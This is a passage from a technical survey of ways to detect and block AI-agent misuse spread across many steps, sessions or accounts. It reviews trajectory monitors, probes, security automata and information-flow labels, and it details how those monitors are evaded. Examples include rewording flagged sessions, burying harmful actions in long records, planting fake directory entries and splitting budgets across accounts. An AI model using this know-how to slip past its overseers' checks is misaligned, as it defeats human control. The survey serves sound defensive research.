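ChainWatch has no measured recall or false-positive rate, because it exists only as a design. Narayan and colleagues traced five published attacks through it by hand, using illustrative values for the 20 numbers. Under the design's rules, it would block four and warn about the fifth. They did not trace any harmless work, and they left the probabilities of moving between stages to be estimated from real data.

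In the banking example, a customer's harmless request to pay a new plumber would produce the same four calls in the same order as the attack. ChainWatch would block this payment too, unless some other feature differs. Narayan and colleagues expect a similar problem with their rule about sensitive data that moves between several services, because many companies routinely move data this way. The ten-call window also limits the rules to fairly quick attacks. Narayan and colleagues chose that window because the attacks in the literature took four to seven calls.

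### Correlated steps and innocent drift

The textbook error rates assume that steps are independent, but an agent's steps rarely are. Suppose a database is slow and an honest agent retries the same query five times. If the detector flags the query once, it will probably flag all five attempts. The flags then add up to 5 × 1.61 = 8.05, which is above the alarm threshold of 6.8. Five false flags in a row would have a probability of one in ten billion if the steps were independent, but here they are about as likely as a single false flag.

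The simplest remedy is to count repeated steps only once. Jung and colleagues did this by using only a visitor's first attempt to reach each address. *E-valuator* uses a more general method, comparing the probabilities of the whole series of scores and accounting for how each score depends on earlier ones. That requires enough recorded trajectories to learn those dependencies.

Ordinary behaviour can also change over time. If a company gives its agents a new tool and the detector's flag rate on harmless steps rises from 1% to 3%, the sum grows just as it would in an attack where half the steps are harmful. The alarm then goes off after a few hundred steps on average, and keeps going off for every agent that uses the tool. Network scan detection has the same problem. Alsaleh and van Oorschot (2011) point out in *Revisiting Network Scanning Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing* that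 computers and services on modern networks come and go, which can make legitimate connections fail.

In theory, the detector in the password study should raise one false alarm per 3,720 batches, or roughly four in eight years at about five batches a day. It raised 12 when Javed and Paxson ran it on logs from which they had removed attacks. (They give the expected number as 16, apparently because they read one alarm every two years as two a year.) Their model allowed for some dependence between logins within a batch, but the ordinary failure rate also fell between 2005 and 2008 and rose again in 2009, which may explain part of the excess.

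Even within one trajectory, normal work can look like a trend toward harm. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026) describes DART, a monitor that adds up changes in a model's internal activity along a direction associated with harm. Ordinary tool use also changed the sum, such as when the agent switched from reading a user's message to reading a tool's output. Subtracting the average harmless change gave an AUC of only 0.750. Also removing the main pattern of variation in harmless work raised the AUC to 0.912.

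A company can re-estimate its baseline regularly to keep up with innocent changes, but a slowly growing attack may then become part of the baseline. Estimating the baseline only from trajectories that someone has reviewed reduces this risk.

It is also safer to set the threshold from recorded harmless work than from Wald's formula, as DART does. To accept false alarms in 1% of trajectories, a company with 2,000 harmless recordings would choose a threshold that only 20 of them cross. This works even when the steps within a trajectory are correlated, as long as future work resembles the recordings.

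## Monitors that read the whole record of an agent's work

Adding up scores reduces each step to a number, so it can't catch splitting by function unless some of the pieces look suspicious. In the surprise party example, booking a room and ordering a cake would both score zero. A language model that reads the two errands together might recognise the party. Its chance of doing so depends on what it reads, how often it judges and what question it answers.

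Pramod and colleagues define a monitor by these three choices, which they call its view, cadence and scoring function. For the agent that copies the customer table in 250 calls, one monitor could read each call alone and rate how dangerous it looks. Another could read the whole record of calls after every tenth call and rate whether the agent has collected more customer records than its task needs.

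### What the monitor reads

The main designs differ in how much of the agent's earlier steps they keep. This table compares how much processing each needs for a task of 250 steps, where each step adds 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) and the monitor judges every step.

| Design | What the monitor reads at each step | Tokens read over the whole task |
|---|---|---|
| Current step only | The new step | 250,000 |
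| Running summary | The new step and a summary of 1,000 tokens | 500,000 |
| Last 20 steps | The new step and the 19 before it | 4.8 million |
| Store of suspicious steps | The new step and the 30 earlier ones that scored highest | 7.3 million |
| Full history | Every step so far | 31.4 million |

Like ChainWatch's ten-call window, a window of 20 steps misses attacks that move slowly.

The full history leaves nothing out, but the monitor rereads all of it at each step, so the total number of tokens it reads grows with the square of the number of steps. Running the monitor only at every tenth step cuts that total from 31.4 million tokens to about 3.3 million, but lets the agent take up to nine steps between checks.

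A running summary takes little compute, but the model that writes it has to choose what to keep before later steps show what matters. A note that the agent opened a list of salaries may seem trivial until the agent also opens the matching list of employees. In *TRACE*, Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe this weakness in MAGE, an earlier monitor with a running memory. TRACE instead compresses the whole trajectory at once into 16 vectors, which a second model reads alongside the original record. The researchers kept the original because a verdict based on the vectors alone would miss local details. On LongSafety, a benchmark of long conversations, MAGE's safety rate (the benchmark's main score) fell from 78% to 55% as the text grew longer, while TRACE's fell only from 79% to 76%. However, TRACE doesn't reduce the amount of reading, because it goes through the full record twice.

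Pramod and colleagues tested a related design, in which one call to a model picks out relevant quotations from the history and a second call scores only those. On split tasks, this design reached an AUC of 0.95, about the same as a monitor that reads the whole history.

A monitor that stores suspicious steps can still consider ones from the start of a long task, using a moderate amount of compute. Its weakness is that it chooses which steps to store by scoring each one separately. The 250 calls to the customer table all look ordinary, so unrelated steps with slightly higher scores could displace them from the store.

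Pramod and colleagues also cite tests with agents built to defeat their monitors. In those tests, giving the monitors more history was not enough on its own, but tracking how suspicion built up helped.

A monitor can also slow the agent down. If the agent has to wait two seconds for the monitor to check each step, a task of 250 steps takes more than eight minutes longer. A company could make the agent wait only before irreversible steps, such as sending data outside the company, and have the monitor check the others while the agent keeps working.

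### A test made for split requests

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, tested whether a monitor does better when it remembers a user's earlier prompts. They first had to write new questions, because some existing ones were so easy that an attacker could get answers from a weak model without safeguards and would have no reason to split them up. Others did not trigger refusals. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of the questions in WMDP, a standard multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge.

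The researchers had GPT-4.1 rewrite WMDP questions into more harmful ones and then applied three filters. Three strong models had to agree on the answer, as a proxy for correctness. A Claude Sonnet model had to refuse the question. Two weaker models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mixtral-8x22B, had to get it wrong in at least four of five runs. Of 4,800 candidates, 4,042 passed the first filter, 1,227 also passed the second, and 50 passed all three. The paper's appendix instead reports 7,500 candidates over three rounds and 57 survivors, from which the researchers removed the seven most similar. The 50 questions are about biology, and the researchers made another 15 about cybersecurity.

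For the detection test, a small model split both the new questions and ordinary WMDP questions into smaller, innocent-looking ones. The monitor had to identify which pieces came from a question that models refuse. This is hard because the pieces that counted as harmless also came from a test of hazardous knowledge, while most real users ask about other things.

Llama-Guard-3-8B, a guard model that judged one prompt at a time, reached an AUC of only 0.60 on the split requests and 0.71 on jailbreaks. Retraining it on a fifth of the prompts raised these figures to 0.76 and 0.89. So even after training on examples of the same attack, the guard scored the harmless piece as more harmful than the harmful one in about a quarter of pairs from the split requests.

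Much of the missing evidence is in the user's other prompts. Brown and colleagues describe people who used language models to apply for remote jobs under false identities. These applicants asked for cover letters and answers to interview questions, as honest applicants do. The provider could recognise the fraud only by looking at many requests together.

### Thirty prompts per user

The simplest memory for a monitor is a rolling window of a user's latest prompts. Brown and colleagues found that this worked when about half of an attacker's prompts were harmful. When harmless prompts made up most of the traffic, they pushed the harmful ones out of the window.

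Their alternative keeps the 30 prompts that the retrained guard scored as most harmful, however old they are. With each new prompt, a model reads this list from most to least harmful and decides whether the user is misusing the service. If so, the provider refuses the user's later requests. The researchers tested this on simulated users with 10 to 400 past prompts.

| Model that judges | AUC without the store | AUC with the store |
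|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard-3-8B, retrained | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.71 | 0.86 |

The larger model gained five times as much, which suggests that a store of past prompts is useful mainly to a model that can work out how they fit together. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the figures without the store appear to measure how well the model ranks single prompts, while those with it measure how well it ranks users.

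False alarms still rose considerably for every model the researchers tried as the share of harmless traffic grew. One likely reason is that an honest user who sends many prompts can accumulate more high-scoring entries than an attacker who sends few. Suppose the guard gives a high score to 5% of harmless prompts and half of harmful ones. An attacker who sends 12 harmful prompts then has about six high-scoring entries in the store, while an honest user who sends 400 prompts has about 20. Only the content of the honest user's entries can show that they are unrelated. Dividing by the number of prompts would protect heavy users, but it would also let an attacker lower their score by adding harmless prompts.

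The design also assumes that the provider can tie the prompts to one user, which fails if attackers change accounts.

### Newer tests

The Llama models in that study are old by 2026 standards. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) reports a similar comparison with a more recent model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The test had 26 attacks, each spread over several sessions, and 28 harmless scenarios, half of which resembled attacks. One monitor judged each session separately, another read the full log of messages from all sessions, and a third read the 50 messages that a ranking program had rated most important.

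Azarafrooz then made the attacks harder to catch. A stronger model reworded each session that the first monitor had flagged until that monitor let it pass, up to a limit of six attempts.

| What the monitor reads | Original attacks caught, out of 26 | Reworded attacks caught, out of 26 | False alarms, out of 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One session at a time | 26 | 14 | 12 |
| Full log | 23 | 13 | 7 |
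| Store of 50 messages | 25 | 19 | 3 |

The first monitor was bound to do worse on the reworded attacks, since the rewording was aimed at it. It is more surprising that the full-log monitor missed half of them, because it had every message and the log always fitted within the amount of text the model can read at once. With the store, the same model had less to read, caught more attacks and raised fewer false alarms. But it caught only six more of the reworded attacks than the full-log monitor did, and the test used one family of models with first-draft prompts.

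A store saves less computation over a full history than the token counts in the first table suggest. When a new prompt begins with the same text as the last one, the computer running the model can reuse its earlier work on that text. A full log grows only at the end, so nearly all of it is reusable. A store sorted by importance changes in the middle whenever a new message enters, and everything after that point needs fresh computation. In Azarafrooz's test, on average only 44% of the store was reusable from one reading to the next.

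In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) designed a monitor for live traffic that avoids most of this reading. GPT-4.1-mini first scores each request by itself. The monitor then groups the request with similar ones, including those from other users. A model reads a group's most suspicious entries together only if the new request scores high or enough suspicion has built up in the group. As a result, about 99% of the traffic had almost no extra delay.

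The researchers split each cyberattack across many conversations and hid them in simulated traffic. With ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, the monitor with memory caught between 81% and 87% of the attacks and wrongly refused something in 2.4 to 3.1% of harmless conversations. A monitor without memory caught 75% at a similar false-positive rate. With a hundred harmless conversations for every harmful one, the monitor with memory caught 66% and the one without caught 55%, both at a false-positive rate of about 1.5%. The monitor with memory also caught attacks up to 31% earlier.

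Memory helped at both levels, but recall fell as harmless traffic grew. A real service would have far more than a hundred harmless conversations per attack. Six testers who spent two months attacking the monitor found that ambiguous examples stayed in its memory too long and caused false alarms. The researchers responded by removing duplicates and showing the model only the highest-scoring entries.

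### Long records that bury the signal

Azarafrooz's full-log monitor was given all the evidence but missed much of it. *Classifier Context Rot* (2026) measures how this problem grows as the record gets longer. It tested whether Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could find harmful actions, such as disabling a firewall, in records of agents' coding work. When 800,000 tokens of harmless work came first, the models missed these actions 2 to 30 times as often as in the original records.

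Harmful actions in the middle of a record were the hardest to find. A model that answered without first reasoning at length caught only 5% of the attacks when 500,000 harmless tokens came before the firewall records and 100,000 came after them. Opus 4.6 did much better with extended reasoning. Reminding the monitor after every tool call to look for harmful actions helped with obvious attacks but not with subtle ones. Having the monitor judge the record more often also helped, because the harmful action was then near the end of the text in one of its readings.

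Each of these attacks took up only a short part of the record. The researchers did not test attacks spread over the whole record, which they expect to be harder to catch. Frequent judging would probably help less there, because no single recent action would reveal a split task. Newer models, such as the Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol tested in DecompBench, may handle long records better.

Long records can cause false alarms too. In *Paranoid Monitors*, Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) lengthened the records of a simulated bank-transfer task. Beyond 30,000 tokens, standard monitors gave harmless records a higher average suspicion score than malicious ones. Changing the alarm threshold can't fix scores that tend to be higher for harmless records. A company should therefore test its monitor on records as long as those its agents produce, because good results on short records may not hold for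 long ones.

### Judging actions or judging words

A monitor can check whether anyone in the conversation wants something harmful, or whether the agent is doing something harmful. Pramod and colleagues found that the choice hardly mattered for tasks that a user had split. Their full-history monitor had an AUC of 0.96 when it judged the intent of the messages and 0.95 when it judged the agent's actions.

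For prompt injection, the score of the monitor that judged intent fell to 0.52, barely better than guessing, while the monitor that judged actions scored 0.985. In the harmless cases, the agent had received a planted instruction and ignored it, so every record contained the malicious words and only the agent's response distinguished harmful cases from harmless ones. Even at its strictest threshold, the monitor that judged intent flagged 63% of the harmless cases.

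A monitor asked to judge only actions can still react to words. Pramod and colleagues also made versions of the split tasks in which the agent refused at the first harmful point. With most of the models they tried, such monitors still flagged between 28% and 48% of these versions.

What a monitor should check for depends on how the company will use the result. If the goal is to stop an agent, flagging an attack that the agent has already refused is a false alarm. But repeated harmful requests matter when the company is deciding whether to close a user's account, even if the agent refused them all. Brown and colleagues' store of 30 prompts serves this second purpose, since it is used to judge the user.

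Asking a model a more specific question can also make it much more accurate. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, gave nine language models short records in which an assistant told a customer a piece of personal data, and asked whether the data belonged to someone else. In the easiest version, another person's data was obviously the wrong kind, such as a blood type in place of a delivery address. A 20-line program got every case right, but the models averaged 58.9%, when guessing would give 50%. Telling them to check whether the value was the right kind for the field raised the average to 83.8%.

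The extra instruction had no effect when the other customer's data looked just like the customer's own, because the record contained no evidence of the leak. For the customer table, a company could ask its monitor how many different customers' records the agent has read and whether the task needs that many. That would probably work better than asking whether the agent's work looks harmful, although a ledger can count more reliably.

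### Reading a model's internal states

A guard model normally classifies text by writing a word such as "safe" or "unsafe". A probe instead classifies text using the numbers inside the model. As a language model processes text, each layer represents the text so far as a long list of numbers. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability of harm. Training changes only the probe's weights, not the model.

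Jiao and Anderson (2026), in *Agent Safety from Within*, found that guard models hold information that their verdicts don't reflect. They distinguished harmful content, which is visible in the words, from unsafe tool use, which depends on context. For example, a user might ask an agent to check an invoice, and the agent might pay it instead. If the supplier and amount are correct, the payment looks fine unless the monitor compares it with what the user authorised.

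To isolate unsafe tool use, the researchers took pairs of trajectories with identical messages and actions that differed only in the description of the tool the agent had called. The verdicts of three guard models ranked the unsafe trajectory as riskier no more often than chance, but a probe reading the same guards' internal activations ranked up to 94% of the pairs correctly. Harmful content and unsafe tool use also left different patterns in those activations, so a probe trained on one was worse at recognising the other.

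Jiao and Anderson built a monitor called TACIT on this finding. It passes the full record through an ordinary open model, Qwen3-4B, and reads the result with a probe, so a company can use it without access to the monitored agent's internals. They compared TACIT with three open guard models on six benchmarks of agent trajectories. They scored the monitors by macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for the safe and unsafe classes. Each F1 score combines recall with the share of flags that are correct.

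| Monitor | Trained on part of each benchmark | Tested on benchmarks left out of training |
|---|---|---|
| Best open guard (AgentDoG-4B) | 62.3 | 61.1 |
| TACIT, single linear probe | 80.7 | 62.6 |
| TACIT, probes from several layers | 86.2 | 65.7 |

The column headings describe TACIT's training, while the researchers used the guard as released. Most of TACIT's lead disappears on unfamiliar benchmarks, which suggests that the probe had partly learned the peculiarities of the benchmarks it was trained on. A company that can label trajectories from its own agents may get results closer to the first column, but it should expect worse results when its agents get new tools or meet new attacks. Some of the benchmarks include risks that emerge only over several steps, but the overall scores do not show how well TACIT catches them.

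Speed is a clearer advantage. TACIT doesn't have to generate a written answer, and its delay was 82% shorter than that of Qwen3Guard, one of the guards in the comparison. This makes it more practical to judge every step.

### Records from the operating system

All the monitors described so far depend on the conversation and the tool calls. King and colleagues measured how much system calls add by giving each of ten detectors the application record (the transcript, prompts and tool descriptions), the system calls, or both. All ten did best with both records when the test included types of attack they had trained on, and seven did when the types were unfamiliar.

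The value of each record depended on the attack. When a tool quietly copied passwords into a log file, detectors averaged an AUC of 0.59 from the application record and 0.98 from the system calls. When instructions were planted in documents that the agent looked up, they averaged 0.91 from the application record and 0.70 from the system calls. These planted instructions changed what the agent wrote but left no distinctive trace in the operating system.

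Each session also produced about 3,500 recorded system-call events, so the detectors worked from counts and summaries. That can make them sensitive to details unrelated to harm. One detector's AUC fell to 0.66 when King and colleagues moved it to a different agent. They traced the drop to a count of temporary files, which the first agent's software created in every session and the second agent's often didn't create at all.

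The detectors judged one finished session at a time, so these results don't show whether system calls would reveal a task split over several sessions. System calls could help when an agent passes work between sessions through saved files, as in DecompBench, because they record which files each session wrote and opened. A monitor would still have to keep the records from earlier sessions and match the files across them.

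## Rules that depend on what has already happened

A monitor that reads an agent's record estimates whether the work is harmful, and the estimate can be wrong. If a company knows which combination of steps it wants to prevent, it can write a rule that forbids that combination. The system enforcing the rule must keep track of earlier steps, because whether a step is allowed depends on the steps before it.

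### The Chinese Wall

Firms that advise several companies have to stop an analyst who knows one client's secrets from advising a competitor. In the 1980s, UK stock exchange rules with the force of law required such barriers. *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) turned the practice into a rule that a computer can apply.

Suppose a firm advises a bank and two competing oil companies, A and B. It groups its files by client and puts competing clients in the same class, so A and B share a class and the bank is in another. An analyst may open a file if she has already opened one of that client's files or has opened nothing in that client's class. A new analyst may open any file. Once she opens a file from one oil company, the computer blocks the other's files, but she can still open the bank's. A fixed list of permissions cannot express this rule, because neither oil company's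 files are off limits until she opens the other's.

Two analysts can still get around the rule. Suppose one may read A and the bank, and the other may read B and the bank. If the first copies A's figures into the bank's file, the second can read them there, even though every access has obeyed the rule. Brewer and Nash therefore added the condition that an analyst may write to a client's file only if she can't read any other client's confidential files. Kessler (1992), in *On the Chinese Wall Model*, objected that this allows a user to write to only one object, and only early on. Kessler's version instead adds new walls to prevent the indirect leak.

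The computer has to keep a single record for each person. Brewer and Nash warn that if it kept a separate record for each program a person uses, anyone could open both oil companies' files by using two programs. A user could do the same by starting a second agent, so the system should keep one record per principal across all their agents.

Separation of duties applies a similar idea to actions by dividing a sensitive job so that no one person can finish it alone. For example, any accounts clerk may enter or approve invoices, but nobody may approve an invoice they entered. Giving the two steps to different agents adds little protection if the same user instructs both, or if both read the same email with planted instructions.

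### States and blocked moves

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) gives rules of this kind a general form, the security automaton. The automaton has a set of states and a list of transitions, which specify the steps allowed in each state and the state that follows each step. When the automaton is in state q and the program is about to take step s, a monitor looks up the next state, δ(q, s). If there is one, the monitor allows the step and moves the automaton to that state. Otherwise, it stops the program.

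Schneider's example forbids sending messages after reading a file. The automaton starts in the state "no file read", which allows every step. Reading a file moves it to the state "file read", which has a transition for every step except sending, so the monitor stops a program that then tries to send a message. A per-step check is an automaton with only one state, and a check that keeps a running total is an automaton whose state is a number.

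Schneider proved that a monitor that has access only to past steps, and can only stop the program, can enforce only safety properties, which are policies that some bad thing never happens. Whether a run complies must depend on that run alone, and every violation must show up after a finite number of steps, with no way to undo it later. Basin and colleagues (2012) note that history-based access rules meet these conditions.

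"The agent eventually answers every ticket" is not a safety property, because in an unfinished run the agent might still answer the remaining tickets. The monitor can block all other actions until the agent answers, but it can't make the agent answer. It also can't enforce a deadline in seconds, because time keeps passing after it stops the agent. A monitor that can also delay steps or insert its own can enforce some more policies, such as holding a payment until the goods arrive.

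Rules about information flow are harder to enforce. A secret influenced a message if the agent would have sent something different had the secret been different, and a single run can't show that, as with the scheduling assistant. A monitor can only enforce a stricter rule, such as forbidding all messages after the agent reads the secret, which also blocks harmless messages.

### An automaton for the customer table

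The company with 50,000 customer records could require approval for any message an agent sends to an outside address once it has read customer data. The automaton for this rule has two states, "no data read" and "data read", and it pauses the agent for approval instead of stopping it.

| Step | State before | Result | State after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ask a courier firm about delivery times | No data read | Allowed | No data read |
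| 2. Read 200 customer records | No data read | Allowed | Data read |
| 3. Email a summary to a colleague | Data read | Allowed | Data read |
| 4. Ask the courier firm the same question again | Data read | Paused, then approved | Data read |
| 5. Email a spreadsheet to an unknown outside address | Data read | Paused, then refused | Data read |

Steps 1 and 4 are the same email, but only the second needs approval. A check without memory would have to treat them alike.

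The rule doesn't count records, so the agent could still read the whole table in 250 calls. The company also needs a budget. The agent could also save the records to a file and send them from a new session, where the automaton would start again in its first state. The rule works only if the company's definition of "message" covers every way of sending data. Schneider warns that a system may have many such ways, some of them deeply buried. For example, an agent with a shell can send data without using the email tool.

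A support agent spends its day reading customers' records and writing to those customers, so nearly every reply would need approval under this rule, and reviewers would soon stop reading the requests. A better rule would let the agent reply without approval to the person whose record it read. The policy language in *Sapien* can express this because it can store a value from one call and compare it with a value in a later call.

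### How such rules did on recorded attacks

Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, wrote five general rules that require an approval before a risky step. The rules cover deletions, switching off protections, payments, sending data out and changing settings or devices. They were tested on recorded runs from existing benchmarks and flagged 71.8% of the 483 attacks in STAC, which are assembled from calls that look harmless individually. They also flagged 36 of 123 harmless runs (29.3%) from AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injection in simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks.

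The recordings contained almost no approvals, so these figures are not a fair test of rules with memory. A rule that requires an earlier approval flags every risky step when there is none, just as a per-step check would.

The five rules missed the other 136 STAC attacks because those attacks ended in kinds of action that none of the rules covered, such as changes to a spam filter or a calendar. This weakness is more lasting, since someone has to name each forbidden combination in advance. Sapien's policies instead list the permitted sequences, and the system allows a call only if the steps so far could be the start of one of them. This blocks unforeseen attacks by default, but it also blocks legitimate work that nobody anticipated.

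Kekatos and colleagues also tested a rule that flagged a payment only if the payee had never appeared in the account data the agent had already seen. Compared with flagging every payment, this rule reduced false alarms from 11 to 6 in 25 harmless banking runs, but it also reduced recall on successful attacks from 79.2% to 70.0%.

However, an attacker can write to the history that such a rule relies on. When the researchers planted one line formatted like a directory entry, the monitor accepted the attacker's account in 94% of the runs it had previously flagged. They fixed this by counting a payee as known only if a lookup by the agent had returned the name. The planted line then never worked, and the rule caught as many attacks as before. The fix would not stop an attacker who controls the directory.

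### Labels that follow the data

The automaton for the customer table records that the agent has read customer data, but not whether a particular message contains any. Information-flow control tracks this by attaching a label to each piece of data. Anything made from that data, such as a copy, translation or summary, gets a label at least as strict.

One kind of label lists who may read the data. If z is made from x and y, only people who may read both may read z:

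readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

Suppose only Ana and the support team may read Ana's record, and only Ben and the support team may read Ben's. The agent can send Ana a reply based only on her record without asking anyone. It can send a summary of both records only to the support team, even if it splits the summary into ten short messages.

A second kind of label marks data as trusted or untrusted. An email from a stranger is untrusted, and so is anything that draws on it. The company can then require that payment decisions draw only on trusted data. This protects against prompt injection even when the planted instructions spread the harm over many ordinary steps.

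However, the standard rule for combining labels doesn't account for data that becomes sensitive only when combined. If a list of employees and a list of salaries are both open, their combination is open too. The company could give each list its own label and restrict anything that carries both, but it would again have to name the combination in advance. Labels also don't show how many customer records someone has received.

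### What labels cost in completed tasks

Labels spread quickly through a language model because nobody can reliably tell which parts of a conversation influenced its answer. The safe assumption is that all of them did, which means one untrusted email makes the whole conversation untrusted.

Several systems avoid this by hiding untrusted text from the model that plans the work. The planner receives only a placeholder, such as "email 1". A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and writes a summary, which is also replaced with a placeholder. The planner can then forward the summary without reading it.

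CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, applies this strictly. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) write in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that CaMeL's plan can't depend on what the tools return. Text planted in a tool's output therefore can't add a step to the plan, but the agent also can't carry out a request such as "do the tasks in this email".

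Microsoft's FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), is more flexible. Its planner can open a placeholder, and the conversation then takes on the label of the text inside. The planner can also ask the second model a yes-or-no question, because a one-bit answer is too short to contain a planted instruction. But the bits from many answers add up, so a company that relaxes its labels for these answers must also limit the total number of bits.

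The researchers tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. In these tests, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary planner and none succeeded when FIDES enforced its policies. The table gives the share of tasks each system completed when nobody was attacking.

| Planner | Office (%) | Travel (%) | Banking (%) | Messaging (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no policy checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
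| Ordinary, with policy checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, with policy checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Hiding text let the agent complete some of the tasks that the checks had blocked, except in travel, where the checks rarely blocked tasks and GPT-4o struggled with the placeholders. With the stronger model o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, so current models may lose fewer tasks. Other failures were deliberate, because many banking tasks require the agent to follow instructions in a file, which the policy forbids.

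The perfect score against attacks depended on the researchers' labels, which marked as untrusted every field that any attack in the benchmark used. A real company has to work out for itself which fields an attacker could reach. The guarantee also covers only data that passes directly from one step to the next, so someone who watches which tools the agent calls may still learn a little about what it read. Costa and colleagues chose not to close this gap because that would essentially mean banning publicly visible actions after any secret read, as Schneider's automaton does.

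Kolluri and colleagues report that label systems such as CaMeL and FIDES reduced task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%. They consider the usual comparison unfair because, in practice, an agent without labels would need a person to approve its payments and messages. They therefore counted the approvals each system would need, assuming the user always agreed.

PRUDENTIA tells the agent about the labels and policies so that it can plan around them. The agent can also ask the user to endorse a piece of untrusted text. If an email lists ten jobs, one endorsement can replace ten approvals. PRUDENTIA completed up to 9% more AgentDojo tasks without approvals than FIDES did, and it reduced the total number of approvals by a factor of up to 1.9. But endorsement concentrates the risk, because if the user overlooks an instruction planted in the email, that one endorsement permits every step that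 follows from it.

A shell is harder to protect because nobody can reliably predict what a command will do. In *Flowsh*, Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026) built a shell that records which files and websites a command reads while it runs. It stores the labels with the files, so they remain when the agent starts a new conversation. This matters when agents use saved files to pass along split work, as in DecompBench.

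The researchers compared Flowsh with a permissive sandbox that asked for approval whenever it couldn't guarantee that an action was safe. On 17 office-type tasks, Flowsh needed 5.8 times fewer approvals per completed task, but its completion rate was 7.9 percentage points lower. On Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, it needed 22.5 times fewer approvals, but its completion rate was 9.7 points lower. When no approvals were available, none of the 19 prompt-injection cases succeeded, even when the attacker fully controlled the model's output after the injection.

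### When labels reach everything

An agent collects more labels the longer it works. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes the end point, where every piece of data carries every label and the labels no longer distinguish one piece from another. The support agent reaches this point as soon as it has read records from enough customers that only the support team may see its output. Every reply to a customer then needs approval again, unless the agent starts each ticket with an empty memory.

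Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated how labels spread through groups of agents. The agents never forgot a label and passed it on with any information they shared. Dividing a task among more agents created more connections to monitor, but it reduced the share of tool calls that involved sensitive labels, because each agent's separate memory helped contain the labels. Giving the sensitive tools to a few dedicated agents, such as one that handles all the banking data, helped further.

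No arrangement stopped the spread completely, so the researchers concluded that companies also need safe ways to remove labels. Their simulation used no language model and measured how far labels spread, not how many real tasks failed.

More precise tracking could also slow the spread of labels. Costa and colleagues describe a method that finds which messages influenced an answer and regenerates the answer from those alone, so that it takes on only their labels. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes Agent-Sentry, which tracks whether untrusted sources influenced the sensitive details of a tool call.

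### Checking the result instead of the steps

A company can also ignore the steps and check what they have produced. For the support agent that saves customer records to a shared folder, a program could count the distinct customers in the folder every night and raise an alarm above 500. The alarm would go off no matter which agent saved the records, over how many sessions, or why.

Such a check can sometimes run before the result takes effect. Flowsh keeps a command's file changes in a separate layer and applies them only if the policy or the user allows it. Data sent over a network can't be taken back, so Flowsh checks each request before it is sent.

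Fixed checks on the result can be too narrow. For example, a check that looks for a stolen file under one name will miss the same file under another. Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026), in *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*, therefore had a language model judge search the changed environment for harm with read-only tools, without seeing the trajectory. A second judge used the same model but saw only the trajectory. The table shows how many confirmed harms each judge found in three sets of tests.

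| Tests | Confirmed harms | Trajectory judge | Environment judge | At least one judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File system | 44 | 30 | 39 | 41 |
| Browser | 22 | 5 | 21 | 21 |
| OS-Harm (general computer use) | 61 | 41 | 39 | 47 |

In the file system and browser tests together, the trajectory judge found 35 of 66 harms (53%), and the two judges combined found 62 (94%). The environment judge found 60 by itself, so nearly all the improvement came from looking at the environment. The trajectory mattered more in OS-Harm, because some agents there had complied with a harmful instruction without changing anything, so the environment judge had nothing to find. Using both judges in OS-Harm also raised false alarms from 6 to 15 in 86 harmless cases.

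Giving one judge both kinds of evidence worked less well than combining two separate verdicts. On OS-Harm, the single judge found 69% of the harms, while the two combined verdicts found 77%. The single judge also investigated less, making about 13 tool calls per case compared with 24 for the environment judge, apparently because it had already read an account of what happened.

The environment judge missed one deletion because it couldn't distinguish a deleted file from one that had never existed. A copy of the environment from before the task would help. Setia and colleagues consider the judge too expensive and variable for live monitoring. They suggest running it once on a set of test tasks and turning the harms it finds into cheap fixed checks. The tests did not include deliberately split tasks, but the number of steps should affect a search of the final environment less than it affects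 a reading of the trajectory.

Checks on the result cannot find harm that someone completes outside the systems the company can read. If a user gets the list of employees on Monday and the list of salaries on Thursday, then matches them on a laptop at home, the company's database does not change. The company could have stopped this only on Thursday, with a rule that denied the salary list to anyone who had already received the employee list.

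## Linking steps across sessions, accounts and companies

A rule that denies the salary list to anyone who already has the employee list works only if the company recognises that the user asking for salaries on Thursday is the one who got the employee list on Monday. Every budget, score and history is tied to an account, so a user who opens a second account starts with a new budget, a new score and an empty history.

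Storing the total with the user's account keeps it from resetting in a new session, but the user can still get a new budget by opening another account. Someone who controls n accounts, each with a budget of B, can take nB. If each account has a lifetime budget of 2,000 customer records, 25 accounts can copy the whole table of 50,000 without any of them exceeding its limit.

Lowering B has the same weakness as lowering the limit per call, because the principal can open more accounts. The company can make accounts harder to obtain, or work out which accounts belong together and give them a single budget. Even partial linking helps. If the company links 20 of the 25 accounts, the principal has six budgets left and can take at most 12,000 records.

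### The copying of Claude

The largest reported cases involve distillation, which means training one AI model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers routinely do this with their own models. Anthropic accuses several Chinese companies of doing it covertly with Claude, which it does not sell in China.

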